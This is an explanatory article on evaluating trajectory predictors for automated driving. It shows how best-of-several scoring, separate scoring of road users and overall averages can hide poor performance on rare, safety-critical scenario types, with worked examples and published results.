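# Evaluating trajectory predictors on rare, safety-critical interactions

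## What trajectory predictors do and how they are scored

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, is the task of estimating where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds, given how they have just moved. Self-driving cars and robots that work among people need these forecasts, because a vehicle that reacted only to others' current positions would brake too late at some junctions and never pull out at others. A trajectory predictor is the model that makes the forecast. In the system described in *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025), sensors and detection software locate nearby road users, the predictor forecasts their paths, and the planner uses those forecasts, the map and the traffic rules to choose the vehicle's own path. A wrong forecast can therefore lead to a wrong decision to brake, accelerate or change lanes.

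Most predictors today are neural networks that learn from recordings of real traffic. Researchers rank them on public benchmarks, which are fixed collections of recorded scenes with an agreed scoring method. For each scene, the predictor receives the first part of the recording, and the score measures how far its forecast is from what happened next. The main score is an average over thousands of scenes, most of which are easy.

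### One case from start to finish

Suppose a self-driving car is nearing a crossing without traffic lights, and a second car is approaching it on the side road at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a benchmark from the self-driving company Waymo, the predictor's input is one second of movement, sampled ten times a second, plus a map with lane centres, stop signs and crosswalks. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) sets the forecast at eight seconds, and its neural networks return six possible futures, each with a confidence score.

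The six predicted trajectories for the second car might be that it drives straight on at the same speed (probability 0.55), brakes and gives way (0.20), turns right (0.10), turns left (0.08), speeds up to get through first (0.05), or stops well short of the crossing (0.02). The planner has to take all six into account. A better-than-even chance that the second car will drive straight through is reason enough to ease off the accelerator. A fraction of a second later, new measurements arrive and the cycle runs again.

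The other driver brakes, and the recording contains only that outcome, although several were plausible. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mode-as-Sequence* that having only one observed future per scene makes training hard. It also makes scoring hard.

### Displacement error and miss rate

The basic quantity is the displacement error: the straight-line distance between the predicted and the true position at a given moment. Call it d₁ at the first step of the forecast, d₂ at the second, and so on up to dₙ at the last. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are then

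ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

FDE = dₙ

Three steps are enough to show the arithmetic, though real benchmarks use dozens. The table gives positions in metres along the side road, and the crossing begins at 27 metres.

| Time | True position | Forecast A | Error of A | Forecast B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 s | 18 | 20 | 2 | 17 | 1 |
| 3 s | 24 | 30 | 6 | 23 | 1 |

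Forecast A comes from the constant-velocity baseline, which repeats the last observed movement. Its ADE is (0 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 2.67 metres and its FDE is 6 metres. In forecast B, the car brakes a little too early, and the ADE and FDE are both 1 metre. The car stays in its lane here, so all the error is along the road, but sideways error would count equally.

The six-metre error in forecast A matters a good deal here because it puts the car inside the crossing after three seconds, when the car is actually still three metres short of it. On an empty road, the same error would be harmless but would receive the same score. Other measures directly check who goes first or whether predicted paths collide, but most people still use displacement error to choose between predictors, as Da and colleagues note.

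When a predictor returns k futures, benchmarks usually keep the error of the best one:

minADE = min(ADE₁, ADE₂, …, ADEₖ)

minFDE = min(FDE₁, FDE₂, …, FDEₖ)

If forecasts A and B are both among the six, and none of the others comes closer, then minADE and minFDE are both 1 metre. The miss rate turns this into a yes-or-no count. On Argoverse 2, another large driving benchmark, *HiMAP* (2026) gives the usual limit of 2 metres:

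miss rate = (cases with minFDE above 2 m) / (all cases)

Forecast A alone would count as a miss, but A and B together count as a hit. Waymo uses different limits, which grow with the length of the forecast and the car's speed and also depend on the direction of the error. At eight seconds, the forecast for a fast car may be off by up to 6 metres along its direction of travel and 3 metres to the side; for a car that is barely moving, both limits are halved. Waymo and Argoverse miss rates therefore measure different things.

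### Why the best of several guesses flatters a model

Scoring only the best predicted future can be justified. If a driver at a crossing could have gone either way, a predictor should offer both possibilities, and averaging over all its futures would penalize it for the one that did not occur.

Picking the best predicted future requires knowing what actually happened. *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* (Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues, 2021) mentions that some researchers therefore call the result an "oracle" score. A planner that receives six predicted futures must act before the outcome is known, so the accurate one may be of little use if the predictor gave it a probability of 0.02.

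Allowing a model more guesses also lowers its error, even if it is no better at modelling traffic. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) showed this in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*. They added random noise to the walking direction in a constant-velocity baseline (a standard deviation of 25 degrees), drew twenty forecasts per person and kept the best. This reduced the ADE over 4.8 seconds on their pedestrian data from 0.39 metres to 0.28 metres, which was lower than the 0.32 metres of Social GAN, a neural network that was also scored on the best of twenty forecasts.

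The effect is large for current models too. On the Argoverse 2 test set, the predictor in *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) has a final error of 4.08 metres when it is scored on a single forecast and 1.17 metres when it is scored on the best of six. A planner receives all six forecasts and cannot identify the best one in advance, so neither figure quite describes the error it has to handle. A reader who sees only the 1.17-metre figure will probably think the system is more accurate than it is on the road.

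Benchmark designers have tried to fix this. Argoverse 2 uses a variant of minFDE that adds a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the predictor gave to its best future, so if two forecasts are equally accurate, the one given a lower probability scores worse. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE "artificially improves" as the number of guesses rises, and proposed a measure adapted from object detection that penalizes confident wrong forecasts. In their test, this measure stopped improving after three to six guesses, while minADE kept improving.

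### Predicting road users separately or jointly

The best-of-several rule has another loophole when there are two or more road users to forecast, because the most accurate forecast for one may come from a different guess than the most accurate forecast for another.

Suppose two other cars meet at the crossing, and the predictor returns only two futures for the pair: both drive on, or both brake. In reality, the first car drives on and the second brakes. Assume a wrong forecast for a car has a final error of 6 metres and a correct one has none. Separate scoring uses the best future for each car. The first car's forecast is perfect in the first future and the second car's is perfect in the second, so the average minFDE is 0. Joint scoring uses the same future for both cars. Either future gets one car right and one wrong, so the error is (0 + 6) / 2 = 3 metres. Separate scoring therefore gives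 a perfect score to a predictor that forecast a collision and a standoff but missed what actually happened.

The two scores differ only in the order of two operations:

separate error = average over road users of (the smallest error among the futures)

joint error = the smallest, among the futures, of (the average error over road users)

The joint error can never be lower than the separate one. In *Joint Metrics Matter*, Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023) describe separate scoring as mixing and matching. They rescored leading pedestrian predictors with twenty guesses each and found that the joint error was often twice the published figure. Their paper is mainly about pedestrians because joint scores had not been widely adopted in pedestrian prediction, whereas Waymo's benchmark has had a joint task from the start.

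Recent Waymo results show that predictors still have much room for improvement. Zhou and colleagues report a miss rate of about 0.12 for predicting road users one by one and 0.38 for predicting them jointly, the task on which their model ranked first in Waymo's 2025 challenge. The joint rate is higher partly because a joint future counts as a miss if any one of its road users is too far off, and partly because the joint task uses scenes that Waymo selected for their interactions, which are harder to predict.

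### Why most recorded traffic is easy

The Kalman filter is similar to the constant-velocity baseline but slightly more elaborate. It keeps a running estimate of position and velocity, corrects that estimate with each new measurement according to how noisy the measurements are, and then extrapolates. Neither method uses a map or accounts for other road users. Both are useful for comparison because a case that simple extrapolation gets right is a poor test of whether a neural network has learned how traffic behaves.

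Many cases are like that, with cars waiting at lights, parked, or driving straight ahead at a steady speed. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) put several driving datasets into one format and found that straight paths make up 54% to 68% of the trajectories in Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes, a third widely used dataset, while U-turns hardly occur. It also graded every case by the final error of a Kalman filter. The easiest band, with an error below 10 metres, holds about 24% of the Waymo cases, 42% of those in nuScenes and 46% of those in Argoverse 2. An error of ten metres is fairly small for these six-second forecasts, since a car at city speed covers sixty metres or more in that time. *CAMNet* (2025) also notes that many road users in Argoverse 2 are stationary or moving very slowly, and *X-TRACK* (2025) notes that keeping to one's lane is the majority class in two standard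 motorway datasets.

The proportion of easy cases depends heavily on who chose them. Waymo deliberately favours road users that do not move in a straight line at constant speed, and on its standard test set the constant-velocity baseline fails badly, with an ADE of 11.0 metres for vehicles against a minADE of 1.34 metres for the best neural network in the original paper. (The network had six tries and the baseline one, so part of that difference is the flattery described above.)

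The baseline does much better on unfiltered traffic. *PRISA* (Bang, Abubakr and colleagues, 2026) tested it on laser-scanner recordings from three city intersections, with forecasts of 2.4 seconds. The baseline's ADE was between 1.8 and 2.4 metres, lower at every site than that of MID, a neural network from 2022, which ranged from 2.6 to 3.7 metres. The best learned model, FlowChain, had an ADE of only about 0.5 to 0.65 metres. *PRISA* attributes the baseline's performance to the fact that most vehicles at an intersection go straight. It adds that the baseline gets substantially worse on turns, where most conflicts arise, but its tables give no separate figure for turning vehicles.

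Dangerous situations are at the far end of the same distribution. Makansi and colleagues observe that the more complex and safety-critical a situation is, the less often it appears in the data, and that fatal collisions do not appear at all. People try to avoid crashing, so collisions are rare. The four datasets that Feng and colleagues combined contain about 1,337 hours of driving. That is about eight months of full-time driving for one person, and most people can drive that long without an accident. The recordings include near misses and evasive manoeuvres, but few of them.

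### Scenario types and their shares

Discussing the rare cases requires sorting the test set into scenario types. A scenario type is a group of test cases that share a kind of movement or interaction, such as merging, turning left across traffic or stepping around an oncoming pedestrian. An interaction occurs when road users adjust to each other because they may want the same space at the same time, as the two cars at the crossing do. Some scenario types, such as a lone car taking a bend, involve no interaction.

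The test share of a scenario type is the fraction of cases in the test set that belong to it, and its road share is the fraction in real traffic. Xu and colleagues found that a road user changes direction by at least 45 degrees in 3,007 of the 24,988 cases in the Argoverse 2 validation set, a test share of 12%. The road share of such turns could be quite different, because its makers searched their recordings for interesting scenes. Waymo's interactive test set is an extreme case because every scene in it contains an interaction by design.

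A good average can hide poor performance on the cases that could hurt someone. On the same validation set, the predictor of Xu and colleagues has a miss rate of 0.28 for the sharper turns and 0.12 for everything else, but its overall miss rate is 0.13, close to the rate for the easier cases. Sharp turns are simple to identify and, with 3,007 examples, plentiful. A cyclist who swerves around an opening car door into the path of a moving vehicle may appear only a handful of times in an entire test set, or never, so a predictor could get every such case wrong without any visible change in its score.

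## How an overall average hides a weak scenario type

Averaging the error within each scenario type and then combining the types gives the same number as averaging over all cases at once. Suppose a test set has N cases, n₁ of them in type 1, n₂ in type 2 and so on, with every case in exactly one type. If e₁ is the predictor's mean error on type 1, the errors of that type add up to n₁ × e₁, and so

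overall error = (n₁e₁ + n₂e₂ + …) / N = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + …

Here s₁ = n₁ / N is the share of test cases that are type 1, and the shares of all types add up to 1. The formula holds for any score that is a plain average over cases, including ADE, FDE, their best-of-several versions and the miss rate.

If the predictor gets worse on scenario type 1 and stays the same elsewhere, the overall average error rises by that type's share of the test set, s₁, times the increase in its average error, e₁. If type 1 makes up 1% of the test set, an extra metre of error on that type adds one centimetre to the overall average.

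In an invented example, 1% of the cases in a test set are of a rare type, such as cyclists swerving around a car door. Predictor A has a mean error of 0.50 metres on the common cases and 2.0 metres on the rare ones. Predictor B has a mean error of 0.45 metres on the common cases and 4.0 metres on the rare ones.

overall error of A = 0.99 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.515 m

overall error of B = 0.99 × 0.45 + 0.01 × 4.0 = 0.486 m

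B's average error is about 6% lower than A's, so it would be fair to call B more accurate on average in a paper introducing it. But B's forecasts for the swerving cyclists are off by four metres, which is twice A's error and far enough to put a cyclist in the wrong lane.

B's 5-centimetre advantage on the common cases lowers its overall error by 0.0495 metres relative to A's, while its 2-metre disadvantage on the rare ones raises it by only 0.02 metres. B's error on the rare cases could grow to 6.95 metres before the two overall errors were equal. At a 1% share, one centimetre gained on common cases offsets 99 centimetres lost on rare ones. A developer who always keeps the version with the lower overall error will accept that trade every time, probably without noticing. Training favours the same trade, since a neural network usually learns by reducing an average error over its training cases.

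### The same arithmetic in published results

Feng and colleagues broke down the MTR predictor's error on nuScenes by the shape of the path, using the variant of minFDE that penalizes low confidence. The overall error was 2.86, close to the 2.58 for cars driving straight. The error was about 4.8 for left and right turns and 8.13 for right U-turns.

Retraining MTR on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo together reduced its overall error on nuScenes by a fifth, to 2.27. The error on right U-turns fell by much more, to 2.98, although U-turns are so rare that chance may account for some of the drop. The error on stationary cars rose slightly, from 2.15 to 2.23.

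The same retraining helped much less on difficult cases, where difficulty is measured by a Kalman filter's final error. MTR's error fell from 2.73 to 2.23 on cases where the filter's error is below 30 metres, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 on those where it is 50 to 100 metres. The drop in overall error from 2.86 to 2.27 can therefore occur with a large gain on one rare group and almost none on another, and readers can't tell from the overall figure which group improved.

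A skewed test set can even favour a model that receives no information about the traffic around it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, studied systems that plan the recording car's own path and are scored on how closely it matches the human driver's. They classed 73.9% of nuScenes as straightforward driving, in which keeping the current speed and direction is good enough most of the time. They built a small network that receives the car's own motion and a driving command such as "turn left", but no camera images. Its average error over three seconds was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for the best version of VAD and 0.46 metres for the best version of UniAD, two full systems that also use cameras.

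The small network has no input showing where the road goes. Li and colleagues found that 2.9% of its planned paths crossed the edge of the road, compared with 1.6% for UniAD. VAD also depended heavily on the car's own motion, since its planned paths got only slightly worse when every camera image was blanked out. Driving straight at a steady speed hardly requires a camera, and the test set contained so much of it that this dependence was hardly penalized.

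### When a different mix of cases reverses the ranking

Predictors A and B change places if the rare type becomes common enough. Let s be the share of the rare type, g the amount by which B is better on common cases, and h the amount by which A is better on rare ones. B has the lower overall error as long as

(1 − s) × g > s × h, which is the same as s < g / (g + h)

In the example, g is 0.05 metres and h is 2 metres, so the ranking flips at a share of 0.05 / 2.05, or about 2.4%.

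| Share of the rare type | Overall error of A | Overall error of B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.515 m | 0.486 m | B |
| 5% | 0.575 m | 0.628 m | A |
| 10% | 0.650 m | 0.805 m | A |

Both predictors are the same in every row, so the winner depends on which scenes the benchmark's designers included, and they may have chosen those scenes with no view on A or B. When both predictors are tested on the same mix of scenes, the ranking can reverse from one mix to another only if each has the lower error on at least one scenario type. If A had the lower error on every type, it would have the lower average on any mix.

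When scores come from different test sets, a predictor that is better on every scenario type can still have a worse overall average. For example, a predictor C with errors of 0.40 metres on common cases and 1.5 metres on rare ones would be better than A on both. But on a test set with 20% rare cases, C's overall error would be 0.62 metres, which looks worse than A's 0.515 metres on the set with 1%. The mix varies a good deal between real datasets. Cases that a Kalman filter forecasts to within 10 metres are nearly twice as common in Argoverse 2 as in Waymo.

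Rock, Bleher and colleagues give a real example in *On the Way to Reliable Trajectory Prediction in Urban Traffic* (2024). They trained one small network in four ways, changing settings such as the error formula and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights). The first test used new recordings from the three German intersections in the training data. The others used a real intersection absent from the training data, a simulated intersection, and a simulated street with oncoming traffic and an obstacle blocking the car's lane.

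One of the four versions had the lowest ADE on the familiar intersections, at 1.89 metres, but the highest on the combined results. Another had an ADE of 2.88 metres on the familiar intersections but did better than the first on each of the other tests, averaging 5.15 metres across them against the first version's 7.95. These figures make g 0.99 and h 2.80 in the formula, so the first version would have a lower overall ADE than the second on any test set with less than about 26% unfamiliar situations. Rock and colleagues point out that most developers test on recordings held back from their training dataset. On such a test, the first version would have looked like the best choice.

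Their combined score counts each unfamiliar test twice and the familiar one once. That is defensible, though someone who expected the car to stay on known streets might weight the tests differently. They acknowledge that combining results this way can hide differences between tests.

### Test share, road share and severity

The overall error weights each scenario type by its share of the test set, which depends on how someone assembled the dataset. A person buying or approving a self-driving car might care about at least two other weights. One is the type's share of real traffic, which gives the error the car would make on an average case on the road. Another is severity, which is how much harm an error does when it happens.

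Using the road share in place of the test share can make the problem worse, because a test set of specially chosen scenes may contain more of a rare type than the road does. If the swerving cyclists have a road share of 0.1%, B's lead over A grows. Severity pulls the other way. Suppose a metre of error on a swerving cyclist does a hundred times as much harm as a metre on a common case:

| Weights | A | B | Lower |
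|---|---|---|---|
| Test share of 1% | 0.515 | 0.486 | B |
| Road share of 0.1% | 0.502 | 0.454 | B |
| Road share of 0.1%, rare errors counting a hundredfold | 0.700 | 0.850 | A |

When the rare type makes up this share of scenarios on the road, A is the better choice if an error on that type is more than about 25 times as harmful as other errors. The factor of a hundred is invented, and the right one is hard to find, but leaving severity out treats all errors as equally harmful.

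Crash statistics show that less common types of crash can cause a disproportionate share of deaths. According to *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, pedestrians were 3% of the people injured in US traffic crashes in 2024 and 18% of those killed. About ten pedestrians were injured for each one who died, compared with about 73 injuries per death among everyone else. Collisions between vehicles, by contrast, made up 71% of all crashes in 2024 and 43% of deaths, according to the National Safety Council's *Type of Crash*.

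These figures cover only crashes, so they don't measure how often cars and pedestrians meet without incident and can't show what share of driving a scenario type makes up. Judging from them, though, a test set that matched crash frequencies would probably still give pedestrians too little weight for anyone concerned with deaths.

*SAIL* (2026), a paper on training predictors for rare cases, describes driving as a "risk pyramid", with frequent low-risk situations at the base and a few near-collisions at the top. If situations are weighted only by how often they occur on the road, a predictor's overall average depends almost entirely on the low-risk ones.

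Safety engineers usually estimate frequency and severity separately. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes a method that multiplies three expected values for each class of scenario: exposure (how often it occurs), severity, and controllability (how well the people involved can avoid harm). The method follows ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics. In a case study, the method's developers estimated exposure from recordings of experienced drivers on a set route, and the other two from simulation.

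The 2023 paper's objection is that exposure also depends on the automated car itself. This seems right, because a car that follows others closely will encounter more emergency braking than one that keeps its distance. The road share therefore depends partly on the system under test, and recordings of human drivers only approximate it.

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes another approach, which avoids averaging across types. It sets a tolerable rate for each level of severity, in events per unit of driving time, and no scenario may exceed it. If the limit for serious injuries were one per million hours, a scenario that a car meets once an hour could cause a serious injury at most once in a million encounters, and one that it meets every thousand hours at most once in a thousand. Because the limit applies to each scenario separately,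 excellent lane keeping can't offset too many collisions with cyclists.

Displacement error measures distance, not harm, and the harm from an error of a given size varies even within one scenario type. Placing a pedestrian on the wrong part of the pavement matters less than predicting that they will stay on the pavement when they are about to step into the road, even if both errors are the same size. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared three planners on 151 difficult scenes, so few easy cases could mask poor performance. They checked whether each planned path introduced a danger that the human driver's path had avoided.

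Of the three planners, the one with the lowest average displacement error (2.44 metres) added a danger in 65% of the scenes, while the one with the highest (2.62 metres) did so in 51%. Three planners with such similar errors can't establish a general rule, but the result suggests that increasing the share of hard cases won't by itself make displacement error a measure of safety.

### Three predictors on Waymo data

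*Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest early demonstration with real traffic that an overall average can hide a weak scenario type. It begins with the example of a car in a busy street. The car's predictor is accurate for people on the pavement, people on marked crossings and vehicles following their lanes, but it fails for two pedestrians who cross elsewhere. The predictor does well on average, but this failure could cause a collision.

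To see how often this sort of thing might happen, they tested the constant-velocity baseline and two neural networks on the Waymo dataset:

- An LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a sequence step by step, uses the road user's own past movement but has no map and no information about others. It returns one trajectory.
- MotionCNN, which took third place in Waymo's 2021 challenge, also uses the map and the surrounding traffic. It returns six trajectories and is scored on the best of them.

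Predictors in Waymo's challenge forecast the trajectories of selected road users only, chosen for interesting behaviour and a balance of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. These trajectories make up about 7% of the dataset. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues scored all three predictors on them first, as is normal in papers, and then on the other 93%. The table gives minADE in metres, averaged over forecast times.

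| Road users | Constant velocity | LSTM | MotionCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, selected | 3.89 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Vehicles, the rest | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Pedestrians, selected | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pedestrians, the rest | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Cyclists, selected | 1.63 | 1.48 | 1.25 |
| Cyclists, the rest | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.18 |

On the selected vehicles, the most elaborate model performs best by a wide margin and the baseline is far behind. On the rest, MotionCNN comes last for all three kinds of road user, behind even an untrained baseline, although MotionCNN was the only model given six attempts at each case.

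For vehicles, MotionCNN's error is 0.543 metres lower than the LSTM's on the selected cases, but 0.415 metres higher on the rest. By the same formula for the flipping point, MotionCNN has the lower overall error only if selected cases make up more than about 43% of the test set. Waymo's challenge uses only selected cases. If they make up 7% of the vehicles, the same share as in the whole dataset, the overall errors are about 0.51 metres for the LSTM, 0.85 for MotionCNN and 0.87 for the baseline.

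### Results for the eleven tags

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues also tagged every trajectory. Nine tags describe its shape, the road user's behaviour or how long the sensors had tracked it, and two record whether Waymo had selected it. The values are again minADE for vehicles, in metres.

| Tag | Meaning | Constant velocity | LSTM | MotionCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Keeps close to a straight path | 2.87 | 1.55 | 1.34 |
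| Non-straight | Departs from a straight path | 2.75 | 1.69 | 1.30 |
| Starting | Still while observed, moves later | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| Stopping | Moves while observed, stops later | 1.44 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Still | Still throughout | 0 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Late | First detected 0.3 s or less before the forecast | 1.39 | 1.36 | 1.87 |
| Very late | First detected 0.1 s before the forecast | 1.32 | 1.45 | 2.75 |
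| Full | Detected for the whole observed second | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Reappearance | Disappears while observed, returns later | no cases | no cases | no cases |
| Selected | Part of Waymo's challenge | 3.89 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Not selected | All other trajectories | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

A car can be tagged both "straight" and "late". Because the tags overlap, their errors don't add up to the overall error as those of separate types do. Other ways of defining types avoid this overlap.

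The late detections are perhaps the most relevant to safety, since sensors have very little time to observe a child who runs out from behind a parked van. MotionCNN's error more than triples, from 0.84 metres for vehicles detected for the full second before the forecast to 2.75 metres for those detected only a tenth of a second before it. The error of the baseline, which needs just one measurement of speed and direction, rises only from 1.09 to 1.32 metres. For pedestrians detected very late, the LSTM's error is 0.84 metres, the baseline's 1.10 and MotionCNN's 2.37.

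Some types had no cases at all. No trajectory was tagged "reappearance", and no pedestrian or cyclist was tagged "still" or "starting". The pedestrian and cyclist tags are probably missing because a road user counts as still only when moving slower than 0.01 metres per second, and a person shifting their weight could exceed that. A type without cases has a test share of zero, so the overall error would be the same however badly a predictor handled it.

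The selection also sharply reduced the share of "still" and "starting" vehicles. Still cases fell from 53% of the whole dataset to about 0.1% of the selected trajectories, and starting cases fell from 18% to about 0.08%. MotionCNN's average error on still cars is only 0.63 metres, but the baseline predicts these cars perfectly. Because they are so common, they add at least 0.53 × 0.63 = 0.33 metres to MotionCNN's overall error for vehicles, and they account for most of its deficit against the LSTM. A very common type, here cars standing still, can dominate an average on which a very rare type has almost no effect.

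Averaging over time also hides differences between predictors. The baseline's error on selected vehicles was 3 centimetres at a tenth of a second ahead, slightly lower than that of either neural network. At 7.6 seconds it was 27 metres, compared with 16 for the LSTM and 10 for MotionCNN. An emergency braking system depends mostly on the short forecasts and a system that plans for fuel economy on the long ones, so they might reasonably use different predictors. MotionCNN's worst vehicle forecast at 7.6 seconds was nonetheless off by 150 metres, compared with 120 for the LSTM's.

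### What the difference in training explains

This comparison has a large confound, which Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues deliberately disclosed only after the first results to show how much such details matter. They had trained the LSTM on all trajectories, while the ready-made MotionCNN had been trained only on the selected ones. Each neural network therefore had an advantage on the kind of data it was trained on. MotionCNN's training data included almost no parked cars, so it is not very surprising that it predicted they would move.

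The study therefore can't show that an LSTM is a better design than MotionCNN, or that simple predictors generalize better than complex ones. It also can't show how MotionCNN would have performed with the full training data. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues expect the model would have improved on the remaining trajectories, but say it is unclear whether it would have become worse on the selected ones.

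The baseline's results don't have this problem because it isn't trained. Its error for vehicles is six times as large on the selected trajectories as on the rest, so the two groups do differ in difficulty, and any average over both depends on their proportions. Someone who downloaded MotionCNN because of its challenge result and ran it on every car in view would still have got worse forecasts for most of them than from the baseline. The training data caused this, but the challenge score didn't show it.

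Later studies have made cleaner comparisons by keeping the model fixed. Feng and colleagues changed only the training data when they retrained MTR, so the fall in its U-turn error can't come from a better design. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) trains one predictor, QCNet, with several methods and lists errors on difficult cases beside the overall errors, so readers can check whether a gain on rare cases made predictions on common ones worse. The paper's own method generates extra training scenes similar to those the predictor gets wrong, and it halves one measure of extreme errors without making the overall results worse.

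### When the average for one type misleads

Even when cases are sorted into types, the average for each type can hide failures. The constant-velocity baseline has the lowest error on "starting" vehicles, 0.82 metres, just ahead of the LSTM. But these vehicles were all stationary during the observed second, so the baseline predicts that they will stay where they are and misses the start in every case.

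This happens because a car counts as starting if it moves at any point in the next eight seconds. Suppose it waits for six seconds and then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, covering 4 metres by the end. A forecast that it never moves has no error for the first six seconds and a growing error after that, which gives an ADE of about 0.33 metres and an FDE of 4 metres. Another predictor forecasts the start, but one second too early, and so places the car 9 metres along by the end. Its ADE is about 0.79 metres and its FDE is 5 metres.

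The second forecast is much more useful to a planner deciding whether to drive past the waiting car, but it has more than twice the average error. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues warn against taking the baseline's first place as evidence that it can predict starts. To find out which predictor can, an evaluation would need to measure something other than average error in each case, such as whether the forecast includes a start and how many seconds early or late that start is.

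## Ways of sorting test cases into scenario types

Besides using tags, as Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues did, researchers sort test cases by how people walk around each other, how close two road users came to colliding, how large a simple model's forecast errors are, or how large the tested model's own errors are. Some use an algorithm to find groups. Two sensible methods can select almost entirely different cases as the hard ones, so a claim that a predictor is better on rare cases means little until the reader knows how its developers chose those cases.

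Four questions help in judging any method of sorting test cases. One is whether the label depends on what happened after the forecast began. If it does, a car can't compute the label when it makes the forecast, and selecting cases by that label changes what the score measures. Suppose a hundred cyclists approach an open car door in the same way and five of them swerve. A predictor that gives each cyclist a 5% probability of swerving is exactly right, but it appears to greatly underestimate the risk if the test set contains only the five who swerved.

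If the label depends on the model under test, two models may also be tested on different cases. Labels can overlap, as those tags do, in which case the errors by type don't combine into the overall error. Most methods also have a cut-off, and moving it slightly may change which model scores better.

### Rules for pedestrian interactions

Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi (2020), in *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds*, introduced TrajNet++, a pedestrian benchmark whose cases they sorted by fixed geometric rules. Each case has one primary pedestrian, whose path the predictor must forecast. The rules use the recorded positions of that person and everyone nearby, including positions in the forecast period, and they apply in this order:

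| Label | Rule for the primary pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Static | Walks less than 1 m in total |
| Linear | An extended Kalman filter forecasts the final position to within 0.5 m |
| Interacting: leader-follower | Follows someone heading the same way for more than 2 s |
| Interacting: collision avoidance | Meets someone coming head-on at any moment |
| Interacting: group | Has someone alongside throughout, at a nearly constant distance averaging 1 m or less |
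| Interacting: other | Has someone ahead within 5 m at any moment |
| Non-interacting | Fits none of the rules above |

The extended Kalman filter is a version of the Kalman filter that also handles curved motion. "Ahead", "alongside" and "head-on" each have a tolerance of 15 degrees to either side.

Suppose a woman is walking along a pavement and a man comes towards her. She steps aside and ends up 0.8 metres from the position the filter predicted. The error is more than half a metre and the man was straight ahead, so the case counts as collision avoidance. If she had ended up only 0.4 metres from the predicted position, the case would count as linear, even though she still avoided him. People often avoid each other with small adjustments, so the linear group probably contains many real interactions.

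The rules can also count people as interacting when neither influenced the other, because they are based on where people are. For example, a man who turns into a shop while a stranger is walking four metres ahead of him counts as interacting. The published rule for collision avoidance sets no maximum distance.

The four interaction subtypes overlap. In the ETH test scene, 639 of the 1,137 cases are interacting, but the subtype counts (192 leader-follower, 152 collision avoidance, 172 group and 244 other) add up to 760. Two friends walking side by side towards a stranger would count as both group and collision avoidance.

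The mix of scenario types also varies a lot by location. Groups make up 25% of the cases in Zara02, a test scene, but only 1.4% in one of the train station recordings in the training data. In that recording, 28% of the pedestrians are following someone.

The rules also put the Kalman filter at a disadvantage in one of the benchmark's comparisons. A case can only count as interacting if the filter missed by at least half a metre, so the filter was guaranteed a poor result on those cases. Its FDE on them is 1.69 metres, compared with 1.14 to 1.30 for the neural networks that Kothari and colleagues trained. They attribute the filter's high error to its ignoring other people, which is surely part of the cause, but so is the selection. Comparisons between the neural networks don't have this selection problem.

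### Road layout, difficulty and length of path

For cars, Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli (2023), in *CRITERIA*, sorted about 39,500 validation cases from the first Argoverse dataset into twelve groups. Each case gets three labels:

- Road layout: "turn" if the lanes near the car's route include a junction with a left or right turn, and otherwise "cruising".
- Difficulty: the 10% of cases with the highest minFDE, averaged over all the models in the comparison, are hard, the next 45% medium and the rest easy.
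- Length: a true path of more than 28.8 metres in three seconds is long, which means an average speed above about 35 km/h.

Every case belongs to exactly one of the twelve groups. The "turn" label describes only the map, so a car that drives straight through a junction also gets it. Cases labeled "turn" make up 85% of the hard cases and 55% of the easy ones.

Chen and colleagues compared five neural networks. HiVT was the most accurate overall, with a minFDE of 0.96 metres, and TNT was the least accurate, with 1.73 metres. The study also measured the share of each network's predicted paths that a car could plausibly drive. A path counted as plausible if it stayed on the road, roughly followed the direction of its lane and kept to normal acceleration.

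| Group | HiVT, easy | TNT, easy | HiVT, hard | TNT, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising, short | 0.971 | 0.944 | 0.818 | 0.894 |
| Cruising, long | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.902 | 0.885 |
| Turn, short | 0.937 | 0.908 | 0.827 | 0.875 |
| Turn, long | 0.972 | 0.936 | 0.706 | 0.798 |

Of the five predictors, HiVT ranks first in every easy group and last in three of the four hard ones. Weighting each group by its number of cases gives HiVT the highest pass rate (0.925) and TNT the lowest (0.909). Chen and colleagues' published overall score gives harder cases more weight, and on that score TNT is highest (0.861) and HiVT lowest (0.812).

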